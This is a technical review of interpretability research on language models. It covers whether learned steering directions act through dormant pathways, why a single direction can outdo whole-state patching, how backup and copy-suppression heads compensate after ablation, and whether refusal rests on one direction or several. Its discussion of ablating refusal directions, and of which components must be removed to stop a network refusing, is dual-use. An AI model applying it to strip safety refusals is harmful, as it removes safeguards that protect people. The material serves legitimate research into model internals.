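### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen then trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the gender task, with visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family. An experimenter using these directions would have measured a high interchange intervention accuracy but learned almost nothing from it about how the model normally chooses a pronoun.

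The share was much lower on the verb task in GPT-2, at 0.2 to 7 percent, because the model's own signal is strong there and the planted pathway gave DAS less of an advantage. But on the same task, the share was 17 to 26 percent in Pythia-1.4B, about 46 percent in Pythia-6.9B and 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. Shares were much lower for in-range pathways, at 6 to 25 percent on the gender task.

A direction can also depend on a dormant pathway it was not trained on. Liu and Chen applied directions that DAS had learned on the unmodified models to the modified ones, at 0.2 to 4 times their normal size. These directions could not have been fitted to the planted units, but on the gender task with visible pathways, 31 to 77 percent of the successes were pathway-dominated. This is relevant to steering, because researchers routinely choose strengths that push activations well beyond their usual range.

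The researchers also kept DAS from using most of the model's genuine signal by excluding the 32 directions along which the activations varied most and the direction DAS had learned on the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2, DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 percent of examples with visible pathways, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Changing the training objective made DAS rely less on the planted units, at least in GPT-2. Liu and Chen added a penalty for pushing the later MLP layers away from their natural activations. On the gender task, with visible pathways, ordinary DAS succeeded 94 to 98 percent of the time, almost always through the planted units. With the penalty, it succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time, and under 5 percent of those successes were pathway-dominated. When DAS had no access to the genuine signal, the penalty made it succeed less often, but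 92 to 100 percent of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated.

These percentages apply only when the model contains a strong shortcut. Pushing one planted unit one standard deviation past its threshold shifts the logit difference by 3, while some of the prompts had a margin barely above 1. The experiment shows that DAS will use a shortcut that is easier to exploit than the model's own mechanism, but it does not measure how often trained models contain such a shortcut.

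### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen ran the HPC test on models with nothing planted in them and counted a successful intervention as suspect if its HPC was above 1. For whole-state patching, differences of averages, ordinary DAS, and DAS directions mixed with random ones, at most 0.8 percent of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

In most models, even restricted DAS appeared to work by routes the model normally uses. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction excluded, it succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples across three tasks, including IOI. None of its 2,232 successes was suspect. Liu and Chen conclude that the genuine signal probably extends beyond the few excluded directions. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' argument that an effect found in an unexpected subspace need not be an illusion.

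The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes were suspect with one variable direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these suspect cases came from interventions on the last token at layer 20, where whole-state patches and differences of averages produced no suspect cases and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The model normally uses the neurons involved, but the interventions drove them outside their usual range, so they are not dormant in the sense of being normally silent. Liu and Chen call the suspect cases candidates because clamping can overstate how much a decision depends on abnormal activity if later layers respond to the clamp.

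The 0.8 percent figure is good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons taking abnormal values, but it is very little evidence about other kinds of unused route. To measure what their test would have caught, the researchers applied the same cutoff to the planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route that runs through attention or another token.

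### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison covers any kind of route, including attention. They begin with published results in which patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, which seems odd because the whole state contains the direction. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported a DAS direction for sentiment that scored 109.8 percent on a measure where patching the whole state scores 100. In CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. Researchers usually take a larger effect as a sign that they have isolated a concept more cleanly.

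The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Let $\Delta = h_A - h_B$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each direction. To first order, meaning that we ignore curvature, adding a vector $r$ to the state changes the output by $w\cdot r$. Patching the whole state adds $\Delta$, and patching a direction $d$ of length one adds $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$. Their effects are therefore

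$$G = w\cdot\Delta, \qquad e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Now take a full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ at right angles to one another, with one for each dimension of the state. Between them they make up the whole of $\Delta$, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(d_i) = w\cdot\Delta = G, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad e(d_1) - G = -\sum_{i=2}^{n} e(d_i).$$

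The first direction, $d_1$, can have a larger effect than all the directions together only if the others combined push the output back. This can happen even if $d_1$ isn't a cleaner representation of anything.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. Let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the input changes only the first coordinate but the output depends on both. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching the first coordinate alone. Patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, about $(0.92, 0.38)$, adds $(0.85, 0.35)$ to the state and changes the output by 1.21. The effect exceeds 1 because the patch adds 0.35 to the second coordinate, which doesn't differ between the two inputs. Patching the remaining direction would subtract the same 0.35, with an effect of −0.21.

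The halfway direction always gives the largest effect. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$, and $G$ is positive, the maximum is

$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees, as in the example, and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees, because $G$ shrinks to zero while the halfway direction still has an effect. At exactly 90 degrees, $\Delta$ can serve as the disconnected direction and $w$ as the dormant one, which gives Makelov and colleagues' construction. Their illusion is thus the extreme case of an effect that occurs to a lesser degree at almost any angle.

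### Changing only the objective

Whether a method reaches the maximum effect depends on what it optimizes. An *effect-seeking* objective keeps improving as the effect grows. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for DAS, is nearly effect-seeking because the loss keeps falling as the desired token becomes more probable. A *target-aimed* objective is lowest when the effect equals a chosen value. A difference of averages uses neither objective, since researchers compute it from the activations without running the intervention.

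Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, the last state before the output. Everything the model has computed passes through that state, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole input. They trained one-dimensional DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and analyzed 1,168 combinations of task and model. With cross-entropy, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of them. Its typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

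They then kept the network, prompts, search method and random starting directions the same, and changed only the objective, to the squared error from the whole-state effect. The median gap between the DAS effect and the whole-state effect was then 3 percent, so the original objective accounts for most of the excess.

The algebra also predicted the size of the excess. On tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the readout direction was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times that of the whole change. The angle measured on the training examples predicted the largest effect of any single direction on new examples, typically to within 2 to 6 percent, excluding one model that caps its logits.

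Inside the network, the whole-state effect is no longer known in advance, so they measured it at 18,221 sites in six models of up to a billion parameters. A site is one region of the sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites (90 percent). The excess at those sites was typically 14 percent of the effect of swapping the entire input.

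Patching a single direction can have a much larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. In one test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the input was the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source version replaced the positive words with negative ones. Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 shifted the verdict by 9 percent of the full effect, while patching only the DAS direction there shifted it by 86 percent. Holding all later attention patterns at their original values reduced the DAS effect to 9 percent, so the direction had worked mainly by changing how strongly the last word attended to the verb.

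This happens because a head's attention to a token depends on a score it computes from the state there. Copying the whole state changes that score only to the extent that the two inputs differ in something the head reads. A learned direction can include a component that the head reads but that is the same for both inputs. Intervening along that direction can then raise the attention even where the real change of input would not. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of the summed excess but only 10 percent of the summed whole-state effect.

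The choice of training target matters here too. Training with a squared error to match the full effect of the input still overshot, since most sites carry only part of that effect. Training to match the site's own whole-state effect produced an effect close to that target. A plain difference of averages, which involved no such training, also came close.

A learned direction might have a larger effect than the whole state because the state holds two genuine features that work against each other and the direction isolates one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this on six verb-agreement tasks, where the original pairs changed the noun as well as its number ("senators" against "minister"). With new pairs that changed only the number, the effect of DAS still exceeded that of the whole state by about the same amount. This rules out the change of noun as the explanation, but only for verb agreement.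 The algebra alone doesn't distinguish a real opposing feature from a remainder that merely undoes what the learned direction added.

### A reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should do three things:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as the amount the site adds when patched together with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger.
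2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to it. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If the learned direction has an effect and the whole state doesn't, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. The check takes at most five patched runs of the model for each pair of test inputs.

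The check gives sensible but limited answers on Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 results. The MLP direction fails the third step because patching the whole layer had no such effect. Patching the residual-stream direction had a somewhat larger effect than patching the whole state, so the second step discounts the difference, even though other evidence showed that the model uses this direction. In the three-unit network, the check fails altogether because patching the spurious direction changes the output exactly as much as patching the entire state. The check tests only whether an effect is too large for the network to have produced at that site, so it can miss a direction that produces an effect of the right size by a route the model does not normally use.

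Counting answers can also hide cases where a DAS patch has a larger effect than patching the whole state. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where this happened, both patches produced the desired answer on every test pair, and the difference was visible only in the logits.

The check also changes how some published results look. In CausalGym, DAS is the only method that consistently beats whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped two token positions, which lowered the scores of several other methods on 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error fixed, the difference-of-averages method reached 96 to 98 percent of the whole-state score on those tasks in the five models they reran, while DAS stayed at about two to four times that score. The sentiment direction that scored 109.8 percent may not exceed the whole state's score, because a rerun gave 114.7 percent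 with an interval from 85 to 137.

### Comparing the two estimates

Tanyel and Ayvaz also counted the sites where DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even with help from another region. They found 4,300 such sites among the 18,221, or 24 percent. Liu and Chen's figure of 0.8 percent is much lower, but the two studies counted different things.

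Liu and Chen counted only interventions that changed the answer, at places where the model was likely to hold the relevant information, and only if abnormal MLP activity supplied more than a normal run's worth of the decision. Tanyel and Ayvaz counted any detectable effect, at every site the change of input could reach. Their median effect was 4 percent of the full effect, and nine in ten were below 43 percent. Holding attention fixed removed three quarters of the summed effect at these sites, and Liu and Chen did not test attention. So both findings can be true. Learned directions often have small effects at sites the model doesn't seem to use, and interventions that flip an answer by forcing neurons into abnormal states are rare on the tasks tested so far.

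### What this means for value directions

Neither study examined refusal, honesty or harmfulness. Their tasks mostly involve grammar, names and facts, and the closest to a value is sentiment. Nearly all the models were base models without chat training. The rates could be higher or lower for value directions, since they differ widely even between the verb and gender tasks. If a model represents a value only weakly, interventions on it might be more likely to work through a shortcut, as they were in the gender task.

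The results suggest that vectors trained to produce value-expressing answers, such as those from the three trained methods that Abootorabi and colleagues tested, deserve more suspicion than directions computed as a difference of averages, because training optimizes them directly for their effect. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is a difference of averages, and in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, patching along such directions had roughly the same effect as patching the whole state. This is mildly reassuring, but Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions partly by their effect, which brings back a little of the same problem. They also steered and ablated, whereas Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patching.

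*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a study of moral judgment by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, comes closest to the measurement needed. The researchers took 100 moral dilemmas from two fictional series, told each one in both a sympathetic and a condemning tone, and asked the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-4B for a yes-or-no verdict. In the base model, a probe distinguished the two tones with 92 percent accuracy, but the tone moved the verdict by only 0.04 logits, indistinguishable from zero. In the chat model, it moved the verdict by 12.18 logits. Patching the whole state at the last token in layer 20 of the chat model recovered 52 or 89 percent of that shift, depending on the direction of the patch.

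An experimenter could combine the two 2026 tests at a site like this one to find out whether a value direction works by the model's normal route. They would patch the direction between matched prompts at its natural size, patch the whole state at the same place, and compare the two effects in logits, first with attention free and then with it held fixed. They would then clamp the later neurons to the ranges they take in ordinary runs with the same verdict. If the direction has about as much effect as the whole state, and its effect survives the clamp, a dormant pathway is unlikely, though the test could miss one that stays within those ranges. If the direction moves the verdict but the whole state does not, the model doesn't normally use that route.

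The base version of Gemma would make the clearest test. Tone hardly affects its verdicts, so patching the whole final state does almost nothing, but it is mathematically possible for patching a single direction within that state to have a large effect. An experimenter could train DAS to change the verdict on half of the dilemmas and test it on the other half. If it succeeded, it would have found a moral direction that can be read with a probe and patched to change the verdict, even though the model's own verdicts don't depend on it. Repeating the comparison across many value directions and chat models would show how common such cases are.

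## Whether compensating components switch on or were already opposing

After an experimenter removes one component, a later component sometimes contributes more to an output. The later component may have been inactive until the removal activated it, or it may have been opposing the earlier component all along and stopped once that component was gone. The experimenter can't distinguish these two cases from a single deletion.

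Two hypothetical small networks each output a tendency to refuse, and in both, a component called the driver writes +1 to that output. The first network also has a *reserve*, which writes nothing while the driver works and adds 0.6 once the driver is lost. The second has a *counterweight*, which always writes −0.6 times whatever the driver writes.

| Run | Reserve writes | Output | Counterweight writes | Output |
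|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Driver removed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver at half strength | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Later unit removed | – | 1 | – | 1 |

In both networks, removing the driver has a direct effect of −1, but the later unit's contribution rises by 0.6 (the self-repair), so the output falls by only 0.4 (the total effect). Two other interventions distinguish the networks. Halving the driver leaves the reserve's contribution at zero but raises the counterweight's by 0.3. Removing the later unit from the intact network leaves the output unchanged in the network with the reserve, but raises it from 0.4 to 1 in the network with the counterweight.

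The difference affects how we should read the ablation and what a developer should delete. In the first network, the driver supplies the whole output in every ordinary run, so a total effect of −0.4 understates its role. To stop this network refusing, a developer has to remove the reserve as well as the driver. In the second network, the driver never adds more than 0.4 on balance, so −0.4 is the right figure. Removing the driver is enough to stop this network refusing, and removing only the later unit would make refusal stronger.

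### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing component is attention head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what it does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from the last word back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

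The weights show that this behavior is general. For 96 percent of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that same token more than to any other. For 85 percent, the token it attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 77 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

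On the IOI task, the name mover heads predict the right name, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction because the name has already appeared in the sentence. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, head 10.7 has no prediction left to suppress, so it stops opposing the right answer. McDougall and colleagues added up the increases in every later head's direct contribution after the ablation. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39 percent of the total.

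This partly explains why models tolerate ablations that never happen in normal use. Copy suppression lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, and self-repair is a side effect. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. They don't know why such heads form.

The other heads that responded, the backup heads, attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more, and they copy what they attend to.

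### Turning the driver down by degrees

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Areeb Ahmad and two colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from influences already present in the intact model. Deleting a component completely gives only one measurement, which can't show whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion to the change, so they varied the driver's signal in steps.

In one experiment, researchers asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers identified a *core* of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the right answer.

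Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the opposite statement, and $m$ the midpoint. A *dose* $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose the neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +1.5 on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal. Setting a neuron to its average comes closer to a dose of 0, though not on every prompt. When the researchers did this to name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 Small, 40 percent of prompts received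 a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and gave the unit the activation it has on the opposite statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. They then recorded how far the logit margin for the right answer fell. A positive contribution $E$ supports the right answer and a negative one opposes it. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose that

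$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly it follows the core. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight. One with a positive $\gamma$ is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

In Llama-3-8B, for example, one neuron's own contribution is −0.015 and its $\gamma$ is −0.032. It contributes −0.047 in the intact model, −0.015 when the core is silent and +0.017 when the core is reversed. The last value is positive because the neuron still opposes the core, which now pushes toward the wrong answer.

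The researchers tested 81 units downstream of the core, such as single MLP neurons and single output channels of attention heads. They chose these units from the weights alone, because each promotes or suppresses words like "true", "wrong" or "lie". Sixty-eight had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may reflect how the researchers chose the units more than it reflects the models. The other 13 may also be connected to the core, but too weakly for the experiment to detect.

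They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because interpolating between the two neighboring measurements predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error. The response is smooth and roughly straight, and it levels off for most units beyond −1.

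If these slopes reflect connections that exist before any intervention, the weights should predict the slopes. For each unit, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes aligns with the directions the unit reads, relative to random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, the alignment ignores sign, so it doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlated with the units' contributions in the intact model about as strongly as with their slopes.

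Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response here, based on three neurons in three models. Rushing and Nanda attributed around 30 percent of a head's direct effect to it. The figures don't conflict, because a swap replaces the core's output with one of similar size, while a deletion shortens the residual stream.

The same response appeared in the versions of the models without chat training, so chat training didn't create it. But apart from a test on IOI, all of this evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token.

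### What a negative slope leaves open

A reserve can switch on gradually. Suppose the later unit writes $0.6(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the driver's strength, so it is idle at full strength and writes more as the driver weakens. The counterweight writes $-0.6s$. Both outputs are linear in $s$ with a slope of −0.6, so both rise by 0.3 when the driver is halved. Halving the driver therefore can't distinguish a graded reserve from a counterweight. They still differ in the intact network, where the reserve contributes zero and the counterweight contributes −0.6.

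A straight line with a negative slope rules out a switch but allows a reserve. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* defines counterweights broadly enough to include both reserves and components that oppose the right answer. Most of the 52 units it labels as counterweights do oppose it in the intact model, including the six with the steepest slopes, but about ten support it, according to the fitted values. One attention component in Mistral-7B contributes +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 when the core is silent. It helps normally and helps more when the core fails, which is what researchers usually mean by a backup.

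Some of the opposition in the intact model does not depend on the core. The strongest counterweight, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, contributes −2.95 normally and −1.79 when the core is silent. Among the 47 units for which the researchers could calculate the core's share, it was typically 39 percent of the intact contribution.

### Comparing each component before and after a removal

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Zhiren Gong and colleagues, approaches the problem from the other side and looks for reserves. The method ablates each candidate component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary components $S$. The score is how much the candidate's effect grows:

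$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size}\big(\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S\big) - \text{size}\big(\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S\big).$$

An effect is a list of changes $v_i$, one for the logit of each token. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability $p_i$ that the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts:

$$\text{size}(v) = \mathrm{mean}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

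The second run is necessary because the intact model may contain no trace of a backup's role. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let the output be

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary components are present and 0 after their removal, and $b$ is a backup with an activation of 1. Add a unit $n$, also with an activation of 1, that affects nothing. In the intact model, ablating either unit leaves $y$ at 1, and the derivative of $y$ with respect to either is zero. Any score built from a unit's activation, derivative and ablation effect must therefore rate $b$ and $n$ equally. Once the primary components are gone, ablating $b$ takes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

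They tested the score on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the primary set. The goal was to find the eight documented backup heads among the other 141 heads. The score reached an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.758 for measuring effects only in the damaged model. A gradient-based version of the same before-and-after comparison reached 0.938, so the comparison matters more than how effect size is measured. The ranking was less accurate at the very top, where four of the first eight heads were documented backups.

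The backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any damage of similar severity. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, a little worse than guessing. Normalization doesn't explain most of the backups' growth either. When the researchers froze its scale at the intact values, the backups kept 81 percent of their growth and the AUROC rose to 0.983.

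Applied to the small networks above, this score distinguishes what the slope can't. If we take the size of an effect to be its square:

| Later unit | Writes, at driver strength $s$ | Response as the driver weakens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching reserve | 0, then 0.6 once the driver is lost | Sudden | +0.36 |
| Graded reserve | $0.6(1-s)$ | Straight line, slope −0.6 | +0.36 |
| Counterweight | $-0.6s$ | Straight line, slope −0.6 | −0.36 |

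The counterweight's score is negative because ablating it has an effect in the intact network but none once the driver is removed. Ranking heads only by how far their direct contribution rises would mix components that switch on with those that were already opposing. When Gong and colleagues tried such a ranking on IOI, it recovered the documented backups slightly better, at 0.971, but its top eight repeatedly included head 10.7, the copy-suppression head.

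### Looking for backups outside the IOI task

Only the IOI circuit has a documented list of backups, so tests elsewhere are less direct. Gong and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed the four strongest induction heads in each model, along with ten more heads chosen by their score, and measured how much worse the model continued repeated sequences. Removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models.

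However, the best method that used only the intact model did about equally well. Averaged over model families, ablating the heads chosen by the new score did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating random heads, compared with 6.9 times for the heads chosen by the intact-model method. One Qwen model, where both ratios were about 22, accounts for much of each average. These results confirm that the chosen heads matter for induction, but they give little reason to think the heads were hidden in the intact model.

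In a separate test, the researchers removed a set of heads and then froze each remaining head at its intact output to measure how much of the repair came from that head. The score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 combinations of task, removed heads and prompt template, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched for a compact backup for telling living from non-living things and found none. The search used contrasting prompts. A living agent should follow "The bridge was inspected by the", and a non-living cause should follow "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers disabled a connection by giving it the value it had on the contrasting prompt. Disabling the 20 most important connections left at most 6 percent of the effect in any of the four models, while disabling other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least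 58 percent.

When the researchers removed only those 20 connections and searched again, no circuit they found restored more than 6 percent of the effect. If a compact backup circuit had been ready to take over, the first ablation should have done less damage and the second search should have found it.

The search could have missed a backup because it was spread thinly or because of how the researchers disabled connections. They substituted values from the contrasting prompt, which reverses the signal, like a dose of −1, instead of removing it. A backup that responds only to a missing signal might have stayed inactive. Repeating the search with the connections set to the midpoint between the two prompts would test this.

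### The dispute over the IOI heads

Both accounts cover the heads where researchers first saw self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied their signal between the two names. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next steepest. Four of the seven were documented backups. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup was the release of an influence already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues instead describe the same backups as dormant until the name movers fail.

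In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight backup heads as a group already raise the logit difference in the intact model, and they raise it more once the three name movers are removed. Removing only the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 drop from removing only the name movers. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, so the backups contribute 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The backups are therefore neither dormant in the intact model nor, as a group, opposing the name movers.

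The increase is also gradual. The researchers turned the name movers down in four equal steps and measured how much removing one backup then cost, on average:

| Name movers' strength | Average cost of removing one backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 0.104 |

This is almost exactly a straight line, $0.104 - 0.057s$, where $s$ is the name movers' strength. The backups appear to contribute somewhat in the intact model already, and to contribute gradually more as the name movers weaken.

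Much of each account can therefore be true. The influence of the name movers on the backups is present in every ordinary run and acts in proportion, as Ahmad and colleagues say. It reduces support for the right name, as Gong and colleagues say. The attention patterns that McDougall and colleagues found explain how, because the name movers' prediction makes the backups attend less to the name. The weights are consistent with this mechanism. Across the ten later heads, slope size correlated at 0.82 with how well the core's output aligned with the weights that determine where each head attends, but did not correlate with its alignment to the weights that determine what the head copies.

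Some of the compensation on this task also comes from components that were already opposing the right name. Removing the name movers raises the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. It raises the contribution of the 133 remaining heads, which include 10.7 and 11.10, from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16. So about half of the heads' response comes from the backups and half from heads that, taken together, had opposed the right name.

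The accounts still conflict over individual heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents head 10.6 as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the same head's slope is indistinguishable from zero. Differences in method could explain the conflict. The first paper removed three name movers entirely and measured direct contributions, while the second reversed the signal of two and measured total effects. The second also lists only a slope for each IOI head, not the head's own contribution, which would show whether the head favors or opposes the correct answer in the intact model.

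One experiment could settle most of this by turning down the signal from the same three name movers in steps, from full strength to zero. At each step, the experimenter would remove one later head at a time and record the change in the logit difference. A counterweight would oppose the right name when the name movers were at full strength, and its effect would approach zero as they faded. A switching reserve would have no effect until their signal fell below some threshold. A graded reserve's effect would start at zero or above and rise steadily as the signal fell.

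An experimenter can measure how much of the repair each group of heads is responsible for by removing the name movers while freezing that group at its intact outputs. The name movers had contributed 2.52 to the logit difference directly, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28, so the model had made up about 2.24. When Gong and colleagues also froze the eight backups, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, roughly a quarter of what the model had made up.

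The same test is still missing for the copy-suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and for those heads and the backup heads together. The joint test matters because each group can compensate for the other. If the backup heads are frozen, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so the copy-suppression heads suppress it less and make up part of the loss. Freezing one group at a time would then understate what each contributes.

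## Whether refusal depends on one direction or on several

For the IOI task, researchers know which heads produce the answer and which heads take over when those are removed. Nobody has such a list for refusal, and the evidence on how many directions it depends on seems to conflict. Removing one direction sharply reduced refusal in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, yet later studies found several refusal directions in similar models.

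Much of the conflict comes from the phrase "refusal has several directions", which can mean three things. Researchers may be able to find several directions that track refusal. Several directions may each be able to make a model refuse. Or refusal may survive the loss of any one of them. Only survival is redundancy, and the other two claims don't imply it. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two refusal directions in the same model:

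| How the directions relate | Steering along either one | Ablating only $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both overlap with a single driver | Model refuses | Can stop refusal |
| $a$ registers harm and activates $b$, which triggers refusal | Model refuses | Stops refusal |
| $a$ serves one category of request and $b$ another | Model refuses | Stops refusal in $a$'s category |
| Each can produce refusal without the other | Model refuses | Refusal continues |

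Steering gives the same result in every row, so it can't show which arrangement a model has.

### Many directions around one driver

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions for their effect on refusal instead of subtracting averages. They then looked for whole regions of directions that have this effect. A *concept cone* with perpendicular basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination

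$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero. With two basis directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well ablating each one stopped refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened faster in smaller models.

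A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but it doesn't require more than one mechanism. Let $r$ be the only driver of refusal, let $e$ be a perpendicular direction that has no effect, and suppose the model refuses whenever the projection on $r$ exceeds 2. Now take

$$b_1 = \frac{r+e}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{r-e}{\sqrt2}.$$

The directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ are at right angles. Adding $4b_1$ or $4b_2$ to a harmless state at zero raises the projection on $r$ to 2.83, which is above the threshold, so the model refuses. If a harmful prompt gives the state $3r$, ablating $b_1$ leaves $1.5r - 1.5e$ and ablating $b_2$ leaves $1.5r + 1.5e$. In both cases the projection on $r$ falls to 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the model doesn't refuse. Both directions therefore pass the two-sided test, even though refusal depends only on the projection on $r$.

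Wollschläger and colleagues also show that perpendicular directions can affect each other through later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of averages. Ablating either one weakened the other's presence in the later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. If $h_\ell$ is the ordinary state at layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{-b}$ is the state when $b$ has been absent throughout, the condition is

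$$\cos(h_\ell, a) = \cos(h_\ell^{-b}, a) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, b) = \cos(h_\ell^{-a}, b)$$

at every layer they examine. In words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other.

Wollschläger and colleagues trained a series of directions, each to be approximately independent of the difference of averages and of all the earlier directions. Each new direction had a smaller effect on refusal, but still a much larger one than a random direction. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating several together stopped more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference of averages. Ablating several differences of averages from different layers did not produce this gain. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

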